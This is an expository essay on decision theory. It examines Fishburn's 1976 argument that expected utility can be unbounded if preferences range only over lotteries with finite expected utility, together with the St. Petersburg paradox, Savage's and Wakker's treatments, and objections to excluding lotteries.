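# Fishburn's 1976 defence of unbounded utility by restricting the set of lotteries

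## The St. Petersburg argument for bounded utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics, statistics and much of philosophy, of how a rational person ranks options whose results are uncertain. Each possible outcome has a number, its utility, and the person ranks options by their expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. Theorists have long disputed whether utilities can grow without limit or must have a ceiling. By the early 1970s several had derived both a ceiling and a floor from axioms that look harmless. Peter Fishburn, an American decision theorist, answered them in a short paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1976. He argued that the theory allows unbounded utility, provided that a person's preferences range only over options whose expected utility is finite.

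### Lotteries, utilities and three axioms

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. It is simple if it has finitely many possible outcomes. For example, a lottery that gives $100 with probability 0.3 and $200 with probability 0.7 is simple. Its expected utility for a person with utility function u is 0.3u($100) + 0.7u($200). A mixture of two lotteries is the lottery you get by tossing a biased coin and playing one of them on heads and the other on tails.

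In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that nobody has to assume utilities at the start, because they follow from conditions on preference. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, states the theorem for preferences over all simple lotteries, with three conditions:

- Ordering: the person can rank any two lotteries (ties allowed), and the rankings are transitive.
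- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers.
- The Archimedean axiom, also called continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture of them is worse than B.

Preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a function u on outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

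The Archimedean axiom, which matters most below, in effect forbids treating any outcome as infinitely better or worse than another. Fishburn illustrates it with a choice between two options. Option A is a dollar for certain. Option B is two dollars, unless n flips of a new penny all land heads, in which case the chooser is executed. Anyone who prefers A however large n is violates the axiom. With 100 flips the chance of execution is about one in 10^30, and defenders of the axiom point out that people run larger risks whenever they cross a street.

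The three conditions do not require u to be bounded. Utility is unbounded when every outcome has a finite utility but no finite number caps the utilities of all outcomes. A person who values money in strict proportion to its amount has unbounded utility and satisfies all three conditions. A simple lottery always has a best prize, so its expected utility is finite, but the expected utility of a lottery with infinitely many possible outcomes may not be.

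### The game and Menger's improvement on it

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the first famous lottery of that kind in 1713. Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, describes it as follows. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The game pays $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 if on the second, and $2^(n−1) if on the nth. The nth toss is decisive with probability 1/2^n, so the expected payout is

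1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + ...

which grows past every finite sum. A player who goes by expected money should therefore pay any price for a ticket, and yet people rarely offer more than $10.

Daniel Bernoulli's answer, in 1738, was that the player should average usefulness, since an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. He took the gain from a small addition to be inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. For a player with wealth w who pays c for a ticket, the expected change in utility is the sum over n of

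(1/2^n) × [ln(w − c + 2^(n−1)) − ln w]

and this sum converges. Someone who owns nothing else and gets the ticket free should value it at exactly $2. Gabriel Cramer had suggested the square root ten years earlier, which puts the same ticket at about $2.91.

Logarithmic utility makes the expected utility of the original game finite, but the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that faster-growing prizes bring the problem back. Suppose the nth prize is e^(2^n) dollars, which is about $7 on the first toss, $55 on the second, $2,981 on the third and nearly $9 million on the fourth. The nth prize has a logarithmic utility of 2^n and a probability of 1/2^n, so each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, and the total is infinite. The same construction works for any unbounded utility function, because for each n there is some outcome with a utility of at least 2^n. Below, "the St. Petersburg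 lottery" means the lottery that gives a utility of 2^n with probability 1/2^n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Arrow and Priebsch (2014) point out in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* that Menger considered a bounded utility function, found it unsatisfactory, and conjectured instead that people underestimate small probabilities. He could reasonably reject the conclusion that utility must be bounded, because the case for a bound needs a contradiction. An infinite expected utility is odd, and people are reluctant to pay for a gamble that has one, but neither fact is by itself a contradiction.

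### How the contradiction arises

Suppose u has no upper bound. Pick outcomes x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on, each better than the one before, with u(x_n) at least 2^n. Let P be the lottery that gives x_n with probability 1/2^n. Also take a bad outcome b and a better outcome z. The plan is to show that any mixture of P and b, however little P it contains, is better than z.

1. For any whole number k, let P_k be the lottery that agrees with P up to x_k and pays only x_1 wherever P would have paid more than x_k. This is an upper truncation of P. It is a simple lottery, and its expected utility is more than k, because each of its first k prizes contributes at least 1.
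2. P is at least as good as P_k, since the two differ only where P pays something better.
3. Let α be any probability above zero, and mix P with b so that P has probability α. By independence this mixture is at least as good as the same mixture of P_k with b.
4. The mixture with P_k has expected utility greater than αk + (1 − α)u(b). Since k can be as large as one likes, some k pushes this above u(z).
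5. So the mixture of P and b is better than z, and this holds for every α above zero.

The same reasoning shows that P is better than z. Since z is better than b, the Archimedean axiom requires some mixture of P and b to be worse than z, but none is. Even if α is one in a trillion and b is the execution in Fishburn's example, the mixture is better than z. Arrow and Priebsch give a shorter version of this argument to explain why lotteries with infinite expected utility are inconsistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A parallel argument with worse and worse outcomes shows that utility is also bounded below.

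In addition to unbounded utility and the three axioms, the contradiction needs dominance, the principle that a lottery does not get worse when better prizes replace some of its prizes. Step 2 relies on this principle. Though it seems obvious, it does not follow from the three axioms once lotteries have infinitely many outcomes. Fishburn proves this with an example in which the outcomes are 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with utility equal to itself. He assigns utility 0 to certain non-simple lotteries, and mixing determines the utilities of the rest. Ordering, independence and the Archimedean axiom all hold over every lottery on these outcomes, and utility is unbounded. But some lotteries whose prizes are all worth at least 1 rank below a guaranteed prize of 1, which few people would accept in order to keep utility unbounded.

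The argument also requires P and its mixtures with b to be in the domain, the set of lotteries over which the person's preferences are assumed to be defined. This premise is easy to miss because it does not look like a claim about preference. If P is not in the domain, it cannot be compared with P_k in step 2, and the Archimedean axiom does not apply to it. Fishburn denied this premise in 1976.

### Where the lottery enters

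David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick, in their work on statistical decisions in the 1950s, took the domain to be all discrete lotteries, meaning those whose possible outcomes can be put in a list. This domain is closed under countable mixtures, which means that for any infinite list of lotteries in it, with a probability for each, the lottery that first draws one of them and then plays it is also in the domain. Fishburn treats this closure as a separate structural condition. It guarantees that the domain contains the St. Petersburg lottery, which is a countable mixture of x_1 for certain, x_2 for certain and so on, and which no finite mixture of certain outcomes can produce.

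His own proof of boundedness from closure is shorter than the one above. The axioms give every lottery in the domain, including P, a real number as its utility. He splits P into its first n prizes and the remainder. The first n prizes contribute at least n to u(P). The remainder has probability 1/2^n and, by dominance, is worth at least as much as some fixed outcome y once n is large. So u(P) is at least n + u(y)/2^n for every large n, which is impossible if u(P) is a real number.

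Leonard Savage's system in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) admits St. Petersburg gambles without a closure condition. Savage started from states of the world and acts, where an act is any function that assigns an outcome to each state, and he derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts. He assumed that these preferences are complete over all acts. One of his postulates also allows the states to be divided as finely as one likes, so there are disjoint events B_1, B_2, B_3 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The function that assigns x_n to every state in B_n is therefore an act, and the preferences must rank it.

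Here the contradiction arises differently, from comparing that act, f, with a slightly improved version, g. Fishburn shows that f is better than every fixed outcome by comparing it with its own truncations. Replacing x_1 with a better outcome on B_1 gives g, which is also better than every fixed outcome. Savage's dominance postulate then makes f at least as good as g, because f is better than any outcome g could deliver, and g at least as good as f for the same reason. The person must therefore be indifferent between them. But g is better than f on B_1, which has probability one half, and identical to it elsewhere, so g is strictly better by Savage's sure-thing principle, under which states where two acts agree do not affect the choice between them.

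In 1954 Savage thought that his postulates left open whether utility is bounded, and he remarked that assuming a bound would bring "a certain mathematical awkwardness" in practice. Fishburn recounts that he and Savage found the mistake some years later, while working on the theory that became the tenth chapter of his book, and he describes the proof as essentially Savage's. Before defending unbounded utility in 1976, Fishburn had therefore helped to discover one of the main results against it.

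Which postulate is responsible for bounding utility is a matter of judgement. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, observes that most writers attribute the bound to the postulate about dividing states and the one about dominance. He attributes it to completeness over all acts, which fits the diagnosis above, and supports this with a version of Savage's theorem that relaxes only completeness and admits unbounded utility. Still, excluding the St. Petersburg lottery is harder to justify in Savage's system than in Blackwell and Girshick's. They could drop closure under countable mixtures and keep a natural set of lotteries, but Savage's acts are just functions, so anyone who wants to exclude some of them needs a reason for excluding those in particular.

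### The exchange of 1974 and Shapley's dissent

Wakker notes that Kenneth Arrow had found that a system similar to Savage's also implies bounded utility. In February 1974 the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* printed a comment by T. M. Ryan on the use of unbounded utility functions, followed by Arrow's response. *Preferences over all random variables* (Assa and Zimper, 2017) quotes the economist Nielsen's summary of the outcome, written ten years after the exchange. Nielsen's summary was that if a utility function u is increasing and concave on non-negative amounts (each extra dollar adds no more utility than the last), and a random amount has a finite expected value, then its expected utility is finite too.

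A concave function never rises above a straight line that touches it, so u(x) is at most s + tx for some constants s and t. Expected utility is then at most s plus t times the expected amount, and it cannot fall below u(0). An economist can therefore use an unbounded function such as the square root without getting an infinite expected utility, as long as every lottery in the model has a finite mean in money. A lottery with Menger's prizes has an infinite mean, so it does not meet this condition.

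Nicolaus Bernoulli's original game also fails the condition on money, although its expected utility is finite under a square-root utility function, so the condition is stricter than it has to be. It also assumes that having nothing has a finite utility, which is false for logarithmic utility. But like Fishburn's answer, it restricts the lotteries and leaves the utility function alone. Forty years later, Arrow and Priebsch consider the same two options and choose to bound utility instead. They observe that restricting the lotteries would exclude "fat-tailed" distributions, in which extreme results keep substantial probability, and that such distributions are popular in models of climate change.

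The game theorist Lloyd Shapley (1976) argued in *Lotteries and Menus* that whether utility can be unbounded is independent of the considerations around the St. Petersburg game. For one thing, a game with a largest prize can still be a problem for anyone who values money in proportion to its amount. If Nicolaus Bernoulli's game is stopped after 2,000 tosses, for instance, the expected payout is $1,000, which hardly anyone would pay to play, even though the largest prize is finite (a sum with 602 digits). The problem comes from treating money as utility, and capping the prize at such a large sum does not remove it.

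Shapley, by contrast, held that the logical difficulty with unbounded utilities arises even without lotteries, when a person simply picks from a "menu" of ranked outcomes. His central example is a game called "Blank Check", whose name suggests the problem that a person free to fill in any sum has no best sum to choose. His claim seems right about the paradox but less clearly right about the proof. A bounded utility that climbs towards its ceiling without reaching it also leaves the person with no best sum, although any large enough sum then comes as close to the ceiling as one could want. And the contradiction with the Archimedean axiom depends on mixing P with something bad, which has no counterpart in a menu without chances.

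### Why economists wanted unbounded functions

Boundedness was a practical matter for people who build models. In *A Note on the Representation of Bounded Utility Functions*, Ohlson and Kallio (1975) report that most economists who proposed convenient utility functions for wealth had used power functions or the negative exponential. They add that power functions are open to the objection, which they trace to Arrow, that they are unbounded on non-negative wealth.

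The exponential, u(w) = −e^(−aw) with a positive, escapes that objection only while wealth cannot fall below zero. Portfolio models often pair it with normally distributed returns, which give some probability to losses of every size, so utility has no lower bound. Expected utility is still finite. If final wealth is normal with mean m and variance v, expected utility is −e^(−a(m − av/2)), so the investor ranks portfolios by m − av/2, the mean minus a penalty for variance. A lower bound on utility would invalidate that formula, and the lotteries it would guard against do not appear in the model. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1975) had already given axioms that allow lotteries with infinitely many outcomes and keep every expected utility finite without requiring u to be bounded.

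## Fishburn's theorem and the lotteries it admits

Fishburn (1976), in *Unbounded Utility Functions in Expected Utility Theory*, applied a theory he had published the year before. Wakker describes the 1976 paper as a reaction to the exchange between Ryan and Arrow, and says it restates axioms from Fishburn's other papers for the case where outcomes are sums of money and more is better. The economists Dillenberger and Krishna, who later worked on the same problem, call it the 1975 theory specialized to non-negative prizes. The reasoning is easiest to follow in the general theorem of 1975, which Fishburn repeated in a 1982 book collecting his work on expected utility.

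### The domain and the axioms

The simpler version of the theorem, which Spinu and Wakker (2012) restate in *Expected Utility without Continuity*, assumes that probabilities are countably additive: the probabilities of exclusive events add up even when the list of events is infinite. The domain contains every lottery that gives a single outcome for certain. It is also convex, meaning that any mixture of two lotteries in the domain is in the domain. It therefore contains all simple lotteries, since each can be built in finitely many mixing steps. The domain is also closed under conditioning, so if it contains a lottery, it also contains the lottery that results from learning that the prize lies above a certain level, below one, or between two.

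Preferences over this domain satisfy ordering, independence and the Archimedean axiom. Together these give a function V that assigns a real number to every lottery in the domain, with higher numbers for better lotteries, and that is linear:

V(αP + (1 − α)Q) = αV(P) + (1 − α)V(Q)

Define u(x) as V of the outcome x for certain. Linearity then makes V equal to expected utility for every simple lottery. It does not do so for other lotteries, because no finite number of mixing steps leads from certain outcomes to a lottery with infinitely many. As Spinu and Wakker put it, V is in principle free to take other values there. A post on the forum LessWrong, *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, proposes to treat the step from finite to infinite lotteries as a separate hypothesis about rationality. Fishburn's theorem replaces the hypothesis with two more axioms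 on preference:

- Dominance: if every prize of a lottery is at least as good as some outcome y, the lottery is at least as good as y. If y is at least as good as every prize, y is at least as good as the lottery.
- Truncation: if P is better than a simple lottery Q, then for some outcome x the lottery P, conditional on a prize no better than x, is still at least as good as Q. A mirror-image condition applies when P is worse than Q.

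This dominance axiom is weaker than the principle behind the proof of boundedness, since it compares lotteries only with outcomes that are certain. Fishburn's truncation axiom discards a lottery's best prizes and scales up the probabilities of the rest, whereas the upper truncations in that proof replace the best prizes with a fixed lesser prize.

The theorem is that V is expected utility on a domain of this kind exactly when both axioms hold. Every lottery in the domain then has finite expected utility, because V takes only real values.

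### How the axioms produce expected utility

Take a lottery P with prizes x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on, each better than the one before, and with probabilities p_1, p_2, p_3 and so on. Let t_n be the probability of a prize better than x_n, and let R_n be what remains of P once somebody learns that the prize is better than x_n. P is a mixture of its first n prizes and R_n, so linearity gives

V(P) = p_1u(x_1) + ... + p_nu(x_n) + t_nV(R_n)

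As n grows, the sum of the terms before the last one approaches the expected utility of P. Any difference between V(P) and expected utility must therefore come from the last term, the tail.

Every prize in R_n is better than x_1, so by dominance V(R_n) is at least u(x_1). This gives the last term a lower bound that tends to zero as t_n does, so V(P) is at least the expected utility of P. If that expected utility were infinite, V(P) would have to exceed every real number, which is impossible because V(P) is itself real. So no preferences can satisfy the axioms over a domain that contains a St. Petersburg lottery. Fishburn's proof of boundedness splits the lottery in the same way, but it assumes closure under countable mixtures, which guarantees that the lottery is in the domain and so rules out unbounded utility. Without that assumption, utility can be unbounded if the domain excludes the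 lottery.

The Archimedean axiom makes V real-valued. Without it, one could rank the St. Petersburg lottery above every outcome and every simple lottery, but no real number would then measure its value.

To bound the tail from above, suppose first that some outcome z is at least as good as every prize of P. Dominance then also gives V(R_n) ≤ u(z), so the last term vanishes and V(P) is the expected utility of P, without using the truncation axiom. If the utilities of the prizes grow without limit, there is no such z. In that case, suppose V(P) is higher than the expected utility of P, and choose a simple lottery Q whose value lies between the two. By the truncation axiom, there is some x such that P conditional on a prize no better than x is at least as good as Q. This conditional lottery is simple, and its expected utility is no higher than that of P, because discarding the best prizes cannot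 raise the average. It is therefore worse than Q, which is a contradiction.

An example shows what the truncation axiom rules out. Suppose a lottery P pays 2^n dollars with probability 2/3^n, for n = 1, 2, 3, .... Its expected utility for a person with u(x) = x is the sum of 2 × (2/3)^n, which is 4. Replacing every prize after the Nth with nothing leaves an expected utility of 4 − 4(2/3)^N, which approaches 4 from below as N grows.

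A person could value each lottery at its expected value plus a bonus. The bonus is the limit, as n grows, of 3^n times the probability of a prize above 2^n, and the domain contains the lotteries with a finite mean for which this limit exists and is finite. The bonus is zero for every lottery with a largest prize. For P it is 1, so V(P) is 5. The bonus of a mixture is the weighted average of the bonuses, so V remains linear, and dominance holds too. Yet this person prefers P to a certain $4.50, even though, for any given sum, P conditional on a prize no greater than that sum is worth less than $4. The truncation axiom forbids this kind of preference, in which the tail has a value that none of its prizes accounts for.

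Spinu and Wakker show that on a large enough domain the axiom follows from the ordinary principle that better prizes never make a lottery worse. This is a reply to the objection that the axiom is there only to get the desired result. To apply their argument to the example, let Q be the lottery that plays R_k with probability 1/3^k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and pays nothing with the remaining probability of one half. Its expected value is 8, so a domain containing every lottery with a finite mean contains Q. The bonus of R_k is 3^k, so each R_k adds 1 to the total bonus. Replacing all but the first m of them with nothing leaves a lottery worth more than m. Since Q is at least as good as every lottery formed this way, V(Q) would have to exceed every number. The bonus is therefore possible only because the person's domain leaves out lotteries such as Q.

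### What the theorem permits

Although the theorem does not establish that anyone's utility is or ought to be unbounded, one example proves that the axioms permit it. If the outcomes are sums of money, u(x) = x, and the domain is all lotteries with a finite mean, then every axiom holds and u is unbounded. Savage had missed a bound that his own postulates implied, and Wakker includes examples of this type to rule out a similar unnoticed bound in his theorems.

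A person with bounded utility can also satisfy the axioms, and their domain can contain every lottery. The axioms are therefore compatible with both bounded and unbounded utility, and whether both remain possible depends on the choice of domain.

With u(x) = x, the domain can include the normal distribution. The set of all lotteries with a finite mean is closed under finite mixtures, because a weighted average of two finite expectations is finite. It is not closed under countable mixtures, because the St. Petersburg lottery is a countable mixture of lotteries that each give one outcome for sure. When utilities are not negative, a countable mixture stays in the domain exactly when the probability-weighted sum of its components' expected utilities is finite. The lottery Q above meets this condition. Wakker notes that Grandmont assumed closure under all countable mixtures in 1972, and that one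 step of Grandmont's proof shows how boundedness follows.

### Is the restriction circular?

Consider again the lottery that pays 2^n with probability 2/3^n, and a second person, whose utility is u(x) = x². The terms of this person's expected utility are 2 × (4/3)^n, which grow with n, so the sum is infinite. The lottery can therefore be in the first person's domain but not the second's, although both face the same prizes at the same odds. Whether a lottery has finite expected utility depends on the person's utility function. But the theorem derives that function from preferences over the domain, so it seems that one must know the function before one can specify the domain.

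A published summary of Nielsen's *Unbounded expected utility and continuity* (1984) describes the difficulty as finding axioms that mention only the preferences and the set of lotteries, without referring directly to utility. Fishburn's theorem meets this requirement because its axioms do not mention u. Finite expected utility follows for any domain that satisfies them, so the proof is not circular. But the theorem takes the domain as given, so it is little help to someone who wants to know in advance which lotteries to include.

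Morris DeGroot answered the charge of circularity in a 1970 book by working in two stages. He first derived utilities from preferences over simple lotteries and lotteries with bounded support, whose prizes all lie between some worst and some best outcome. He then used those utilities to define the class of all lotteries with finite expected utility, and extended the theory to that class. Wakker objects that the conditions in the second stage are not stated in terms of preferences, so nobody could test them directly, and that once utilities are given, expected-utility maximization can be characterized by a tautology. This is a fair complaint about DeGroot's axioms, but it doesn't undermine his answer to the charge of circularity, because everyone's domain includes simple lotteries, and preferences over these are enough to fix u, up to its zero and unit, before anyone has to decide which other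 lotteries to admit.

Wakker concedes that his definitions are somewhat circular, and he describes a way to avoid this using only preferences. The procedure starts with simple lotteries and then adds bounded ones. Next, it admits a lottery whose prizes are bounded below exactly when some simple lottery is better than every simple lottery that the new one dominates. In the example, every simple lottery that P dominates is worth less than 4 to the first person, who prefers a certain $5 to all of them, so P is admitted. For the second person, the simple lotteries that P dominates have no upper limit in value, so no simple lottery is better than all of them and P is excluded. A lottery that is unbounded in both directions is admitted if its truncations are. Each stage uses only preferences that earlier stages have settled.

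That removes the circularity, but the domain still varies from person to person. Another approach fixes one domain for everyone before any utilities are known. Spinu and Wakker discuss a 2011 theorem by Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper, who choose a continuous function ψ, with values of at least 1, and admit every lottery for which ψ has a finite expectation. *Von Neumann–Morgenstern representation*, a section of Föllmer and Schied's textbook *Stochastic Finance*, does the same, as do Dillenberger and Krishna in their reply to the charge of circularity. Since ψ limits how heavy a lottery's tails can be, one can check whether a lottery is in the domain without knowing anyone's preferences.

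Restricting the lotteries with ψ also limits how fast utility can grow. The utility function u can grow no faster than a fixed multiple of ψ, because otherwise one could construct a lottery on which ψ has a finite expectation and u does not. With ψ(x) = 1 + x on non-negative sums of money, the domain is all lotteries with a finite mean. It contains P, so the person with u(x) = x² cannot satisfy the axioms over it. With ψ(x) = 1 + x² that person can satisfy them, but P is then outside the domain for everyone, including the person who would value it at exactly 4. Utility can still be unbounded, but choosing ψ also determines which unbounded functions are allowed. The condition that Wakker credits to Ryan, a finite mean together with concave utility, avoids this difficulty by restricting the utility functions explicitly.

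In a 1971 paper, John Ledyard allowed unbounded utility but considered only lotteries with bounded support. For money, this domain is the same for everyone and needs no ψ. Every lottery in it has finite expected utility under any increasing utility function, including x² and functions that grow much faster. Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper prove a version of their theorem for such lotteries, and *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (2023) gives conditions under which the utility function is also continuous. But the domain excludes P for everyone, as well as the normal distribution, which many economists who wanted unbounded utility were using.

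### Unbounded utility for Savage's acts

Savage's theory seemed to leave less room for a restriction, because his preferences rank every act. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions*, a 1986 paper by Toulet, made room by relaxing the complete ordering of acts, though Wakker found several problems in it unresolved. Wakker's own theorem, from 1993, requires preferences over the simple acts, which have finitely many outcomes, and over any further collection of acts that includes enough of their truncations. The collection need not be convex. Savage's conditions on simple acts remain, and a version of his dominance postulate applies to the rest. Wakker adds two conditions:

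- Every act in the domain is exactly as good as some simple act.
- Truncation-continuity: if an act is better than a simple act, some upper truncation of it is still better. If it is worse, some lower truncation, which replaces the worst outcomes with a fixed better one, is still worse.

Under these conditions the person maximizes expected utility, every expected utility is finite, and u need not be bounded. The first added condition is enough to exclude the St. Petersburg act. That act would have to be as good as some simple act, which has a finite expected utility, but the expected utilities of its truncations exceed any finite level.

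Truncation-continuity is needed in full for acts that are unbounded in both directions. Suppose an act gives utility 2^n and utility −2^n with probability 1/2^(n+1) each, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The gains contribute infinity and the losses minus infinity, so its expected utility is undefined. Such an act can be as good as some simple act and satisfy the other usual conditions, but truncation-continuity rules it out. If a simple act is worse than this act, truncation-continuity requires some upper truncation of this act to be better than the simple act too. No upper truncation can be, because limiting the gains leaves an expected utility of minus infinity.

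Wakker's truncations move the probability of the discarded outcomes to the level of the cut. Fishburn spreads it over the outcomes that remain, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian probabilist, moved it to zero. For the lottery that pays 2^n with probability 2/3^n, with u(x) = x, the three methods give these expected utilities:

| Where the probability above the cut goes | Cut after 2 prizes | After 5 | After 10 |
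|---|---|---|---|
| To zero (de Finetti) | 2.22 | 3.47 | 3.93 |
| Over the remaining prizes (Fishburn) | 2.50 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| To the best remaining prize (Wakker) | 2.67 | 3.60 | 3.95 |

All three approach 4, so here the choice hardly matters. It does matter when probabilities are only finitely additive, as Savage's postulates allow. Wakker's example is a lottery that pays 1 with probability one half. The other half of the probability is spread over the prizes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but every finite set of these prizes has probability zero. With u(x) = x the expected utility is 1/2, so 3/4 for certain is better. Fishburn's simpler axiom then requires that discarding the prizes below some level leaves a lottery no better than 3/4. But discarding the prizes below any positive level removes all of the second half and leaves 1 for certain, so someone who maximizes expected utility violates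 the axiom. If the discarded probability is instead moved to a level of 0.1, the lottery has a value of 0.55, which is below 3/4, and truncation-continuity holds. Fishburn was aware of the limitation and used a more complicated axiom for finitely additive probabilities.

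## Objections to leaving lotteries out

Fishburn proved that unbounded utility is consistent with the axioms if the domain excludes certain lotteries, but it does not follow that a theory of rational choice may exclude them. Anyone can describe the St. Petersburg lottery, and most people who hear the description have some opinion about what it is worth.

### Silence about easy comparisons

A sweetened version of the St. Petersburg lottery adds one unit of utility to every prize, so it pays 2^n + 1 with probability 1/2^n. It is plainly better than the original, since it pays one unit more however the coin lands. But both lotteries have infinite expected utility, so the finite-expectation restriction excludes both and the theory does not rank them. Assigning both infinite value would be worse, because the theory would then rank them as equally good.

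Wakker, who traced Savage's bound to completeness, replies that he knows of no "sensible" complete ordering of options once their expected utilities can be infinite. Some cases support him. In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) describes a lottery that pays (−2)^n with probability 1/2^n. Its prizes contribute −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on to expected utility, so the running total never settles. Goodsell finds it unclear whether this lottery is better or worse than one in which a gain of 2^n and a loss of 2^n are always equally likely. A theory that doesn't compare the two therefore omits nothing that people know. This defence doesn't extend to the sweetened lottery, because everybody knows the answer in that case.

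The missing comparison therefore has to come from an addition to the theory. Wakker suggested one for future work, which economists had used to compare paths of growth: add up the differences between two options instead of subtracting one total from the other. The philosopher Mark Colyvan built a decision theory on this idea in 2008 and called it relative expectation theory. To compare options A and B, one finds how much more utility A gives than B in each state of the world, and averages these differences:

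sum over states s of P(s) × [u(A in s) − u(B in s)]

A is better than B if the result is positive. If the sweetened and original lotteries depend on the same coin, every difference is 1, so the average is 1. When A and B both have finite expected utility, the result is the difference between their expected utilities, so the theory agrees with Fishburn's wherever his applies.

Relative expectation theory requires information about which prizes occur in the same states, but a lottery is only a list of prizes and probabilities and does not contain that information. If the original lottery and the sweetened one depend on different coins, the states that favour the sweetened lottery contribute infinity and the states that favour the original contribute minus infinity, so the average is undefined. Stochastic dominance still gives the right answer. It ranks one lottery above another if the first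 is at least as likely as the second to pay more than any given level, and more likely for some level.

However, stochastic dominance also ranks the St. Petersburg lottery above all its upper truncations. Together with independence, this ranking violates the Archimedean axiom used to prove that utility is bounded. A defender of Fishburn can accept this by keeping the axiom for lotteries in the domain and making weaker comparisons outside it. That seems a modest concession, since one can judge the sweetened lottery better without assigning each lottery a numerical value.

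### Contamination of ordinary choices

The exclusion affects ordinary choices as well as imaginary games. Suppose someone is choosing between tea and coffee, and thinks there is a probability of 10^−12 that ordering coffee will lead to a St. Petersburg lottery. Each prize now contributes 10^−12, instead of 1, to the expected utility of coffee, and infinitely many such contributions still add up to infinity. Coffee is therefore outside the domain, and the theory cannot compare it with tea. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, credits this point to Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson, who call the paradox contagious.

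Richard Jeffrey argued in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is lying, because nobody has an indefinitely large bank. He also considered a treasury that prints whatever it owes, and replied that inflation would presumably make the largest prizes worth too little. *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that the prizes need not be money and could be days in heaven, for example. Jeffrey granted that utility might be proportional to years of happy life, but nobody can guarantee those on the toss of a coin either.

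Goodsell answers that payment need not be guaranteed. The chance of payment can fall towards zero as the prize grows, and expected utility is still infinite if the chance falls slowly enough. For example, if the person offering the game pays a prize of 2^n, once won, with probability 1/n, that prize contributes 1/n to expected utility, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite. If the probability of payment is 1/n² instead, the total is about 1.64 and the lottery is in the domain.

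Even then, larger promises can bring the problem back. Let q(x) be the probability that someone who promises x units will pay. If x × q(x) never exceeds some ceiling, no lottery over promises has infinite expected utility, because the average can't exceed that ceiling either. If there is no ceiling, someone can promise prizes for which x × q(x) is at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. Jeffrey's answer therefore works only if the probability of payment falls at least in proportion to the growth of the promise. That is a reasonable assumption about strangers offering coin-toss gambles, but it would have to hold for every possible source of a large benefit.

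Some of these lotteries do not depend on anyone's promise to pay. If utility grows in proportion to the number of happy lives, expected utility is finite only if the expected number of such lives is finite. Goodsell compares this to asking for the expected mass of all the gold there will ever be, and thinks it "rather optimistic" to settle such questions of physics by decision theory. This seems a better objection than the one about banks, because distrusting a gambler gives us no evidence about the size of the universe. Some philosophers avoid the objection by assigning probability zero to remote outcomes, but this changes the probabilities rather than restricting the set of lotteries.

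If tea and coffee each carry some chance of a St. Petersburg lottery, both options are outside the restricted domain. When the chances are equal, a defender of the restriction can extend the independence axiom to such cases, so that the common part cancels and the choice depends on the drinks again. This does not help when the chances differ. Suppose the chance is 2 × 10^−12 with coffee and 10^−12 with tea. Cancelling leaves coffee with an extra chance of a lottery better than any outcome, and the same reasoning favours coffee even if it is poisoned. The defender must therefore either leave the drinks unranked or accept that a difference of one in a trillion determines the choice.

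*Utility need not be bounded*, a forum post proposing a version of Savage's system that excludes the worst-behaved infinite games, met the same objection. One commenter said that some people assign such games a positive probability and can say which they prefer. The commenter compared ignoring these people to escaping Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting by setting aside the awkward elections. The post's author replied that those people's preferences cannot satisfy Savage's axioms either. That is true, but it shows only that something must be given up, not that it should be the lotteries. Another post, *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, assumes preferences over arbitrary probability distributions, and its author agreed in the comments that one could plausibly reject that premise.

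### Reasoning from what one might learn

Goodsell uses two options to show how unbounded utility conflicts with an attractive way of reasoning about new information. Someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly. The first-toss option gives a prize of 2^n if the first tails comes on toss n. The second-toss option ignores the first toss and counts the second as toss 1. Each option is a St. Petersburg lottery with the same prizes at the same odds, so they seem equally good.

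Now suppose the chooser will learn n, the number of tosses it took to get tails, counting from the second toss. The second-toss option pays 2^n. The first-toss option pays 2 if the first toss was tails and 2^(n+1) if it was heads, which averages 2^n + 1.

| Tosses to get tails, from the second | Probability | Second-toss option pays | First-toss option pays | Average of first-toss option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
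| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 or 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 2 or 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 2 or 16 | 9 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 2 or 2,048 | 1,025 |

The first-toss option is better by one unit whatever the chooser learns. If that makes it better before the chooser learns anything, then the two options are not equally good.

That conclusion relies on the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. Under this principle, one option is at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good given each of a countable list of exclusive and exhaustive events. It is strictly better overall if it is also strictly better given one of those events that has positive probability. Savage's sure-thing principle supports the same reasoning for finite lists. Russell and Isaacs argue in *Infinite Prospects* (2020) that the usual reasons for accepting the finite version support the countable one equally well.

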